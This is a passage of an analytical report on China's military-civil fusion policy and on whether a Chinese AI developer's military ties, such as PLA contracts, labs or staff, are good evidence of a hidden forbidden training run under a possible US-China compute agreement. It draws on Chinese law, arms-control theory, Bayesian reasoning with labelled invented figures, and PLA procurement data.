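# Military-civil fusion and what military ties reveal about the intent behind AI development

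## Military-civil fusion and the question a military tie is meant to answer

Military-civil fusion, or "fusion" for short, is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. It aims to help the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), draw on commercial firms and universities, and to help the civilian economy gain from military research. The policy covers artificial intelligence, among other fields.

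The policy has led foreign governments and analysts to treat a Chinese AI company's military ties as a sign that it is working on something forbidden. Such ties include selling software to the PLA, sharing a laboratory with an arms maker or employing a reserve officer. American policy partly follows this reasoning. An executive order of May 2020 called for denying visas to Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in fusion, and the Pentagon publishes the 1260H list, which names "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States each year.

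A fact used in this way is an indicator, meaning something observable that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly, in this case intent. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, the intent that matters will be the intent to do AI work that the agreement forbids (prohibited intent, from here on). That is narrower than the intent to do military work. The two are easy to confuse, especially under a national policy of mixing civilian and military technology.

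### From Deng to the current five-year plan

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration". Deng wanted state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, both to help the economy and to make the arms makers less wasteful. Hu Jintao introduced fusion under its present name in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the goal expanded to what official language calls an "integrated national strategic system", in which the PLA draws on the technology and money of the whole economy. The Chinese terms usually translated as "spin-off" and "spin-on" refer, respectively, to moving military technology into civilian use and civilian technology into military use. Deng's version was mostly spin-off, while Xi's relies heavily on spin-on because commercial companies now lead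 in fields like AI.

Xi gave the policy its institutions. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) lists the main steps: a central fusion commission that first met in 2017 with Xi as its director, a mention in the Communist Party's constitution that October, and a 2018 strategy outline that the party has never published in full. Provinces and some cities set up their own bodies. The policy's tools are fairly ordinary. The PLA opened a procurement website in 2015 so that new suppliers could see what it wanted to buy. Local governments launched investment funds, universities and companies opened joint laboratories with military partners, and the military services ran technology contests.

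China copied some of this from the United States. A PLA unit founded in 2017 to find commercial technology quickly resembles the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and has a similar name. *Characteristics of and Lessons from the US Legal System for Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2018 Chinese article translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats American legislation as a model. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Chinese experts also call the American system military-civil fusion and regard the United States as the country with the most of it. So these ties are not peculiar to China, although a single national policy to promote them is more distinctively Chinese.

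In recent years Beijing has used the term less, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues note the decline and call the reasons unclear, but judge that the goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. The current five-year plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 (Janes, 2026), supports that judgement. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, Chapter 56 does not contain the word "fusion", and its heading uses "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities" instead. The chapter still covers joint military and civilian planning, shared resources, compatible technical standards, major infrastructure that meets defence requirements, and a better channel for bringing frontier civilian science into the military.

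Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, still treats this chapter as the fusion chapter. The main new element Tang finds is the "green channels", fast-track routes for civilian technology into the PLA. Much of the rest carries over from earlier plans, which Tang takes as a sign that past reforms fell short. PLA purchasing records are the better guide to how well fusion works in practice. The word "fusion" is an unreliable indicator, because a company that advertised its "fusion" work in 2018 and one that never uses the word in 2026 may be doing much the same thing.

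### What Chinese firms owe the state

CNAS found no Chinese statute that compelled companies to take part in military-civil fusion, and a draft law on the subject had made little progress by 2020. This contradicts the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, who said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the Chinese military "under penalty of law". If he had been right, every Chinese AI developer would in effect have been a military one.

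Chinese law does, however, impose broad duties on firms. Article 7 of the National Defense Law requires all enterprises to support national defence "in accordance with the law" (China Justice Observer, *Law of China on National Defense*). According to the official translation, China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), firms must prepare for mobilisation, carry out their tasks once the state orders mobilisation, and give the armed forces "convenience or other assistance" for training and operations. The state may also requisition property for mobilisation, but must pay compensation.

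The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, allows agencies to require their help, and makes those who obstruct the work liable to detention or prosecution. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, pointed out that the statute doesn't define "obstruct", so a firm cannot tell whether failing to help counts as obstruction.

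The most recent change is the revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which the legislature adopted on 28 August 2026 and which took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), it adds a provision that the state promotes "the application of advanced technologies" in mobilisation. Under the April draft, available in Chinese as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), organisations must prepare in peacetime, and certain sectors, including telecommunications and cybersecurity, owe defence service and must train specialist teams in advance. The draft allows officials to requisition civilian facilities and equipment only after the state has decided to mobilise, with separate rules for military exercises. The article numbers differ in the adopted text, but it lists much the same sectors,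 according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells screening of Chinese firms.

Data centres plainly fall within the draft's definition of civilian resources, which includes facilities, equipment and premises used for production or services. In a war, then, the PLA could probably use almost any data centre in China. Because this duty applies to a video-game company as much as to a defence contractor, it can't be used to identify developers with something to hide.

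The duty also does not determine what firms do in peacetime. CNAS accepts that the party-state can pressure a company without any law, but it found that fusion had worked more through incentives than through coercion. Companies also delay complying with government requests. When regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, Didi at first withheld the data and then handed it over on paper. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only about 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work. Because every firm is legally exposed but only some have actual military ties, an analyst might hope to learn something from those ties.

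### Money, institutions and people

In this report, a military tie is any link between an AI developer and armed forces through money, an institution or a person.

The clearest financial tie is a contract, in which a PLA unit buys a language model or a logistics system from a private company and publishes a notice of the award. Grants and investment from a military-backed fund are also financial ties.

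A company can also be tied to the military through an institution. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate, and CNAS cites reports that the lab's work included AI for command and control.

A company can have a military tie through one of its staff. CNAS mentions, for example, an Alibaba vice president who took part in a conference on military big data organised through the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Employing a reserve officer would be a closer tie, but China's National Defense Law obliges enterprises to complete "militia and reserve work", so having reservists on staff may reflect a legal duty more than a business plan.

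These examples differ greatly in how much they show. A laboratory that works on command and control is doing military research, while a conference appearance shows only that one executive went to one event.

### A data centre under a training-run agreement

Whether any of this points to prohibited intent depends on what an agreement prohibits. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines a suitable agreement between the United States and China about training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Any run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips would be forbidden unless it was declared in advance and monitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would check reports of chip use against chip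 inventories. The secretariat could ask for managed access to a site when evidence suggested a breach.

The purpose is to give both countries warning, so that each is less likely to be surprised while they go on developing AI. Daley says this makes sense only if both governments value warning more than concealment.

Suppose a private cloud company operates a large data centre full of advanced chips in a Chinese city and has declared no large training run. Satellite images show the building and its power supply, but not which programs are running. Then an analyst discovers that the company has a military tie, such as a PLA contract. Should the other side now think it more likely that the company is hiding a forbidden run there, and if so, how much more likely?

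### From tie to military use, and from military use to violation

The suspicious reading of a military tie depends on two inferences that are often treated as one. The first is that this data centre is doing military work because its operator has a PLA contract. The second is that the work is forbidden because it is military.

A company's military tie does not always mean that a particular building is used for military work. The contract may be for warehouse software that runs elsewhere, or it may have ended. The company may have wanted the preferential policies promised to military suppliers in the China Daily text of the National Defense Law. Still, the inference from a tie to military use will often be sound. Daley himself expects that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

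So grant it. Suppose the analyst learns for certain that the PLA uses the data centre. The inference to a violation can still fail, because the agreement does not forbid military use. It forbids large undeclared training runs, whoever the customer is. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Below the threshold, or declared and monitored | Above the threshold and undeclared |
|---|---|---|
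| Civilian work | Permitted: running a public chatbot | Forbidden: a company hides a large run from its rivals |
| Military work | Permitted: sorting drone footage, planning supplies, or a large declared run for the PLA | Forbidden: a secret large run for the PLA |

Most military AI work would probably be permitted. McFaul and colleagues collected public PLA award notices for AI-related goods and services, and found purchases of language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems, data processing and smart manufacturing. Much of this work involves running existing models or training modest ones, and most of the contracts with a published price were for relatively small sums. The notices show that the PLA has plenty of lawful uses for a data centre, but they leave out classified purchases, which would include any secret training run.

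A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Write T for the tie, M for military use of the data centre and V for a violation. If the tie matters only because it makes military use more likely, then

P(V | T) = P(M | T) × P(V | M) + P(not M | T) × P(V | not M)

In an invented example, 3 per cent of data centres in military use hide a forbidden run, against 1 per cent of the others. Before learning of a data centre's military tie, an analyst puts the chance of military use at 30 per cent, which makes the chance of a violation 1.6 per cent. The tie is strong evidence of military use and raises that chance to 90 per cent, but the chance of a violation rises only to 2.8 per cent. Even proof of military use would raise it only to 3 per cent, the rate of violation among military users, and a tie, however well documented, provides no evidence about that rate.

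One reasonable objection is that the tie may carry information of its own. A contract with a unit known to run secret computing projects would be direct evidence about V, and the formula above would understate its weight. Another is that military users may be more inclined to cheat, which would raise the ceiling. They have a motive for secrecy that an ordinary cloud company lacks, since monitoring could reveal, as Daley warns, which facilities support national-security work and how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. But a lawful military user has the same reason to turn inspectors away, so inspectors could not tell from a refusal of access whether the user was cheating.

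The terms of the agreement matter more than either objection. If a treaty banned military AI outright, proof of military use would establish a violation, and military ties would be valuable evidence. Current proposals for controlling training tend not to work like that. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, from a draft treaty that goes further than Daley's, would let an international body pause a declared training run because of worrying capabilities or behaviour in the model, regardless of who the customer is.

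Other evidence concerns what a data centre runs, regardless of who ordered the work or whether its use is military. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements suggests requiring data centres to log what their chips do, re-running a sample of that work on hardware both sides trust, and classifying workloads by power draw and network traffic. But logs and re-runs need the operator's cooperation, and under Daley's scheme the secretariat needs some evidence of a breach before it asks to inspect a site. An analyst can find a military tie in public records before anyone has agreed to an inspection.

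## Theory: how far a military tie can shift a judgement of intent

Analysts ask who a developer works with partly because inspecting the technology reveals little about the developer's intent. From outside, a cluster of advanced chips looks much the same whether it trains a shopping assistant or a targeting system. Military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart in some technologies than in others, and political scientists have tried to work out how this affects arms control.

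### Technologies whose military use is hard to see

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. They instead rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. A battleship rates high because merchant ships lack its heavy guns and armour. The rating also depends on whether the military and civilian versions are made by different processes, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable pattern, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is low for nuclear technology, which has few uses beyond strategic deterrence and electricity generation, and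 high for aircraft.

Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so states need closer inspections. High integration makes those inspections risky, because an inspector who comes to check one machine also learns about other machines that use the same parts or stand in the same building. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone", where the inspections needed to detect violations would disclose too much for states to allow them.

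They tested the idea on 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Several changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. Inspections disclose too much, but states can often check from outside |
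| **Low distinguishability** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States need inspections and can tolerate them | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons, drones, and satellites after 1970. The dead zone |

Rockets and satellites are the most persuasive cases because each moved from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted inspectors on the ground, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements on missiles followed. Satellites moved in the opposite direction once spacecraft could dock with them, since a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks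 on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. Relations between the two governments can't be the whole explanation, since they signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979 while getting almost nowhere on satellites.

The evidence for the dead zone itself is thinner. It rests on five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory because the convention has never had adequate verification. They are right about the verification, but Daley points out that ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls also helped to end the talks on inspections.

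Chips and supercomputers are not among the 24 technologies because they are components and means of production rather than weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still quickly rate both in their appendix, as low in distinguishability and high in integration. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and suggest that states regulate how others use it instead of what others build.

An agreement on training runs may have better prospects than this suggests. Vaynman and Volpe's distinguishability concerns the line between military and civilian use, while the agreement Daley imagines separates declared from undeclared large runs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and reaches a more hopeful result. It accepts that military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable and that the technology is widely used, but argues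 that work on superintelligence would probably stand out from most civilian AI work and would not yet be part of the economy.

The first half of that argument is plausible for very large training runs, which need visible amounts of chips and power. Daley places such clusters somewhere between a missile silo, which satellites can see, and a fermenter, which might hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent. The second half is weaker because, although nobody yet depends on superintelligence, many users, including intelligence agencies, depend on the data centres that would train it. Inspectors would therefore still see things their hosts want to hide. Still, it may be possible to detect a forbidden training run even where nobody can tell military from civilian computing.

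### How purpose gets lost between the chip and the battlefield

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) looks for the points at which an outsider could still tell what an AI system is for. Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, focuses on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper examines four factors: the inputs to a model, its capabilities, the use cases of the system built around it, and its deployment.

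Inputs are the hardest to identify as military or civilian. Hickey rates distinguishability as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power. Capabilities become harder to distinguish as models improve, since a model good at long-term planning is useful to both a general and a logistics company. At the use-case stage, Hickey rates software as medium and military hardware as high, because observers can recognise a weapons system's specialised body. At deployment, distinguishability depends on how specialised the military and civilian versions are and on how much civilian progress improves military capability.

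A data centre is thus at the difficult end of the scale. Adapting a trained model to a new task costs far less than training it, so a developer can complete the expensive stage, which an agreement would restrict, before anyone has decided on a military purpose. The chips offer a few clues, since weapons in the field need durable and reliable chips more than fast ones, and Hickey expects them to keep using older designs. But military research and intelligence analysis can use the same chips as everyone else. In those cases, Hickey writes, inferring intent takes a good deal of information about whoever is using the chips, and military ties are one obvious source.

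Hickey proposes a rough measure of spillover. If an x per cent rise in civilian capability raises military capability by y per cent, a ratio y/x near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for most military work, but expected it to rise. Institutional ties also affect the ratio. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early American chipmaker, once earned up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military and NASA, so it had a strong incentive to design for them. By the same logic, Hickey says, an AI company's choice of partners, such as the Pentagon, affects how others perceive its intent.

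However, perceived intent can differ from actual use. Hickey wrote in 2024 that every company producing frontier models was American, and that their usage rules put some limits on military use. Since then, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have released strong models that anyone may download and adapt. An army can use such a model without any contract, joint laboratory or shared staff that would tie it to the developer.

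### The same chip in a different country

Both frameworks rate technologies. In an Oxford MPhil thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) objects that governments never judge a technology in isolation. Taiwan's long dominance of advanced chip manufacturing worries Washington much less than China's technological rise does.

Kot argues that distinguishability also depends on a country's political economy, specifically on how far private firms are subordinate to the state and how closely the civilian and military industrial bases are joined. (Kot calls the latter civil-military integration, which describes a country, whereas Vaynman and Volpe use "integration" to describe a technology.) The higher a country scores on either, the less foreigners can trust that a civilian firm's technology will stay civilian.

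The thesis also lists things an observer might check about a single firm, including its share of revenue from defence clients, executives or directors with a military past, membership of military-linked laboratories, and state or military shareholders. Most of these are military ties. Kot thinks governments rely on these checks while suspicious firms are the exception, and generalise to the whole country once such firms seem to be the norm.

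Kot tests the argument by using the strictness of American export controls to measure how threatening Washington found Chinese technology. From the Korean War until 1971, the United States embargoed China completely because it assumed that anything that helped China's economy also helped its army. In the 1980s, Washington wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and even sold it some military equipment, so nobody needed to separate civilian from military uses. The distinction became pressing after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when the United States banned arms sales to China but American firms still wanted Chinese customers.

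The US government responded by treating civilian and military buyers differently. Under rules from 1996, the computing power above which an export to China needed a licence was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. A 2007 rule kept this distinction. In 2020, about 98 per cent of the $22.6 billion in American exports to China that fell under dual-use controls still went without a licence.

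The sorting then became harder to maintain. Kot counted the Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to restrictions on exports of American technology. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number listed for supporting military use in China rose from 132 to 712, about two-thirds of all new Chinese listings. The official justification cites fusion for 175 companies. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to any buyer in China.

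Kot concludes that declining distinguishability shifted the controls from targeting firms to targeting the country. The sequence of events also fits a simpler explanation, in which the United States came to fear China more, and this fear produced both the controls and the belief that no Chinese firm was truly civilian. Kot raises this objection and doesn't claim to have refuted it. A clean test would compare two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, and such a pair may not exist. Kot also admits that a single case cannot show whether the theory holds for other rivalries, and that the thesis leaves out how China sees the United States. That omission matters because Kot cites scholarship that finds public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese. If mixing alone caused suspicion, American developers should attract at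 least as much of it as Chinese developers do.

The export-control record is further limited as evidence about intent because the number of listings measures American suspicion, which can grow without any change in what firms are doing. Export controls also aim to keep technology from the PLA, so they treat a PLA contract as close to an offence in itself, whereas a training-run agreement would permit most military work. Still, Kot's history is useful because it shows that Washington moved away from sorting Chinese firms by their ties once it believed that ties were everywhere. The mathematics of evidence shows why a very common tie is a poor way to sort firms.

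### The likelihood ratio

During the Cold War the CIA sponsored trials of a formal rule for weighing evidence, which Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes from the point of view of an analyst who took part. The rule is

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border. If such a move is twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the ratio is 2 and the odds on war double. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

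For a military tie, the ratio is

likelihood ratio = share of violators with a tie ÷ share of non-violators with a tie

A violator here is a developer hiding a forbidden training run. Violators are presumably rare, so the bottom figure is almost the same as the base rate, the share of all developers that have military ties.

Zlotnick also explains how a ratio that ought to be high can fall to about 1. Suppose a large country has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks. "No invasion" now mostly means "heavy pressure short of invasion", which would also involve moving troops, so troop movements are almost as likely without an invasion as with one. "No violation" can similarly include both developers with no military business and developers doing lawful military work, who have military ties by definition. A tie can therefore reveal less in a country where more developers do lawful military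 work.

### One tie in two economies

All the numbers from here on are invented to show how the calculation works. In this example, 1,000 developers have enough chips for a forbidden run, and 2 per cent of them are hiding one. That makes 20 violators and 980 non-violators. In a fused economy, where the state encourages everyone to work with the military, 90 per cent of violators and 60 per cent of non-violators have a military tie. In a separated economy, the figures are 60 and 5 per cent.

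| Invented figures | Fused economy | Separated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Violators with a tie | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Non-violators with a tie | 588 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Likelihood ratio of a tie | 1.5 | 12 |
| Chance of a violation, given a tie | 18 of 606, about 3% | 12 of 61, about 20% |
| Chance of a violation, given no tie | 2 of 394, about 0.5% | 8 of 939, about 0.9% |

The formula gives the same answers. Prior odds of 2 to 98 become 3 to 98 in the fused economy and 24 to 98 in the separated one.

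Violators in the fused economy are more likely to have a military tie than violators in the separated economy, but the tie is much weaker evidence. An analyst who studied only known violators would find that nine in ten had ties and might well think this damning, because the study would leave out the 588 tied developers who have done nothing wrong. Even in the separated economy, where a tie is strong evidence, about four in five developers with one are innocent, so a tie there justifies a closer look but is well short of proof.

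A different prior changes the result but not the strength of the tie as evidence. An analyst who already put the chance of a violation at 30 per cent would put it at 39 per cent after learning of a tie in the fused economy. Most of that figure, alarming as it sounds, comes from the prior rather than from the tie to the PLA.

### Missing ties and hidden ties

In the fused economy, an analyst learns more from the absence of a military tie than from its presence. Only 10 per cent of violators lack a tie, against 40 per cent of non-violators, so the likelihood ratio of an absence is 0.25. An absence therefore divides the odds of a violation by four, while a tie multiplies them by only one and a half. An agency with few inspectors could reasonably inspect developers without ties last.

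This only works if finding no tie means that none exists. Suppose violators realise what analysts are looking for, and six of the 18 with ties conceal them. Then 12 of the 20 violators, or 60 per cent, show a tie. This is the same share as among non-violators, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of a violation stays at 2 per cent whether or not an analyst finds a tie. If more violators hid their ties, a visible one would become slight evidence of innocence.

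Concealment weakens the evidence less in the separated economy. If half of the 12 tied violators there hid their ties, the ratio would still be 6, and it would fall to 1 only if 11 of them did. So the economy where a tie is the weakest evidence is also the one where the least hiding makes it worthless. Real weapons programmes have hidden their military ties, and the PLA's public award notices leave out its classified purchases.

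Lawful suppliers also have a motive to hide their ties, because a known PLA contract can put them on an American list. Kot notes that when export controls hit one entity, its owners can set up another under a new name. If lawful and unlawful developers in the fused economy each hid a third of their ties, 60 per cent of violators and 40 per cent of the rest would have visible ties. The ratio for a visible tie would return to 1.5, and the ratio for the absence of one would be about 0.67 instead of 0.25, so it would be much less safe to ignore developers with no visible tie.

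Zlotnick warns that the ratios for several weak ties can be multiplied only when the ties are independent of each other under each hypothesis. Suppose a developer has a PLA contract, a joint laboratory and a retired officer on its board, each with a ratio of 1.5. If the ties are independent, their combined ratio is about 3.4, which raises a 2 per cent prior to more than 6 per cent. But a firm that wins a military contract may well hire a retired officer to manage it and set up the laboratory to carry it out. If the three always occur together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the prior rises only to 3 per cent.

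Zlotnick mentions two other problems that apply to military ties. Evidence ages, so a contract from five years ago is weak evidence of what a developer is running this month. Analysts also tend to believe reports that fit what they already think. Someone who suspects a company will more readily believe a rumour about its military connections and then count the rumour as support for the suspicion.

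### Would a state use its most trusted partners?

The calculation so far assumes that violators acquired their military ties more or less by chance. But a government that wanted a secret training run would choose who carried it out, and would surely prefer people it trusted. If so, close military partners should be far more common among violators than among everyone else.

Research on how to catch secret AI projects supports this argument. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways of checking a stricter agreement than Daley's, one that bans some kinds of AI research. For covert projects, the list begins with whistleblowers. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum that covers the whistleblower's family, and rewards modelled on an American scheme for reporting securities fraud that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Further down, the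 list includes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a very decentralised network would probably need many accomplices, so a project can't easily avoid the risk by scattering its chips over many small sites. A government facing these risks has good reason to keep the group small and to pick people who already hold clearances.

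Those people may be few. Kot expects the PLA to reserve sensitive contracts for firms with the right clearance. According to official sources Kot cites, less than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. That figure covers a broad range of industry, so the share among large AI developers may differ.

The argument is sound up to a point, but it needs a narrower kind of tie than "any link with the military". Even if every violator in the fused economy had a tie, the ratio would rise only from 1.5 to 1.67, and the chance of a violation to 3.3 per cent, because 60 per cent of non-violators also have ties. However carefully the government selects its partners, the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of non-violators with the tie.

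Suppose that analysts ignore ordinary ties and look only for clearance to do the military's most secret computing work, which 5 per cent of non-violators hold. The value of this clearance as evidence then depends largely on who the violators are. Scher distinguishes secret state projects, established developers known to the inspectors, and rogue researchers with few resources. Only a state project has a government picking trusted partners. A company that cheats for commercial advantage, or behind its own government's back, has no special reason to be close to the military and some reason to keep its distance.

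Suppose the state orders half of all violations and gives 90 per cent of those to cleared partners, while the other violators hold clearance at the ordinary rate of 5 per cent. Then 47.5 per cent of violators are cleared, the ratio is 9.5, and clearance raises the chance of a violation from 2 to about 16 per cent. If the state orders only one violation in ten, the ratio drops to 2.7.

A government that knows foreign analysts watch its closest military partners may prefer a civilian developer with no record of defence work, or a new company with no record at all. It may have to use a civilian developer anyway, since the skills needed to advance frontier AI are rare and the army's favourite contractors may not have them. If the state is behind half of violations but sends only 20 per cent of its secret runs to cleared partners, the ratio is 2.5. A cleared partner offers more secrecy but is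 also more conspicuous, and no general theory can settle whether a given government would value secrecy or inconspicuousness more.

| Invented scenario, starting from a 2% prior | Violators with the tie | Non-violators with the tie | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a violation, given the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused economy, any tie | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Every violator has a tie | 100% | 60% | 1.67 | 3.3% |
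| Lawful ties become rare | 90% | 7.5% | 12 | 20% |
| Top clearance only, state behind half of violations | 47.5% | 5% | 9.5 | 16% |
| Top clearance only, state behind a tenth of violations | 13.5% | 5% | 2.7 | 5% |
| Top clearance only, state behind half but avoiding watched partners | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5 | 5% |

A military tie is informative, then, when few innocent developers have it but many violators do. Fewer innocent developers have a rarer tie, such as clearance for a government's most secret work, but outsiders are less able to see it because the government is unlikely to publish who holds that clearance. If outsiders could see only a third of clearances, equally among violators and others, each one they found would be as strong evidence as if all were visible, but they would find few and could conclude little from finding none.

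Researchers can currently measure only one of the two percentages in the ratio. Purchasing records, university data and staff biographies can show how common visible ties are among developers in general. Researchers can only guess at the share among violators, because there is not yet an agreement of this kind to violate.

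## Chinese military purchasing records

The PLA posts requests for bids on public websites for much of its everyday buying, and often posts the winner's name and the price afterwards. These award notices are the best public data on financial ties between the military and Chinese AI companies, because each one records an actual purchase.

McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related goods and services. They know of no larger set in any public study.

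### Counting the PLA's AI suppliers

The team first searched for candidate notices with a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They then classified each notice in two ways, by checking its title against further keyword lists and by using an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether it met a written definition. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. The same model extracted the winner, the other bidders and the price, and staff checked a sample by hand.

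The definition is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes data labelling and any hardware that might run AI. As a result, many of the suppliers sell drones, sensors or ordinary software and have never trained a large model.

Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, the team looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were nontraditional vendors, which the study defines as firms that do not report state ownership. That is a weaker label than "private", and the team thinks many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

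| Organisations with at least two awards | Number | Disclosed value | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The traditional defence industry still gets most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, the conglomerate that set up a laboratory with Baidu, won 90 contracts. The research institutions that won contracts include the Seven Sons, seven universities with long-standing ties to the defence sector. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology firm iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

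Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price. Those prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China's yearly military spending is several hundred billion dollars. The Pentagon's contracts with Western frontier developers are far larger. The PLA's AI buying seems to be growing. The team found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent (the study reports 16 per cent).

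### From a count to a base rate

McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their data represents PLA purchasing as a whole. The data excludes classified contracts, so it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys and would not include a secret training run.

The study also doesn't show what percentage of Chinese AI developers won contracts. It counts 1,560 companies that won contracts, but calculating the percentage would also require a list of Chinese AI developers, which the purchasing records don't contain.

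Even with that list, most of the winners would be the wrong companies to count, because an agreement on large training runs concerns developers that can afford them. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors, 208 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to a firm. This is a rough proxy for size, but it suggests that few of them own a large cluster of advanced chips. The contracts are also too small to pay for one. DeepSeek has said that it spent $5.58 million on computing power, a figure that some AI experts consider much too low, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a syndicated Reuters report. The average contract of a nontraditional vendor would cover about 3 per cent of even that sum.

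The study shows that PLA contracts are widespread among small Chinese suppliers of AI goods. It provides almost no evidence about how common such contracts are among frontier developers, of which there are perhaps a few dozen.

Even a small contract can matter. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that carries out a public contract well may gain access to invitation-only or sole-source work that the PLA never advertises. A $170,000 award could therefore be a company's only work for the military or the start of more that isn't publicly visible. But registered suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation, and military work can bring higher margins than the crowded civilian market. Because companies have these ordinary commercial reasons to bid, a bid is weak evidence of any other motive.

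### What the PLA asked for

An award notice identifies the supplier but often contains little detail about the work. One contract worth almost $700,000 was for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The requests that the PLA publishes before it chooses a supplier are much more specific. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years. They concentrated on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, and read a large part of the collection by hand.

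Some of the requests could have come from a civilian agency. The PLA repeatedly asked for models that predict weather at sea, and also wanted forecasts of tides, currents, waves and fog. Fishing fleets, ports and coastguards need the same forecasts. Probasco and colleagues say that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell from a maritime request whether its purpose is research, routine safety or combat. They assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA. That assumption is reasonable for a study of the PLA, but it doesn't help in judging the supplier.

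With other requests, a company that accepts the job knows it is working on a weapon. The PLA asked for software to recognise underwater targets from sonar data and for ways to improve how torpedoes home in on them.

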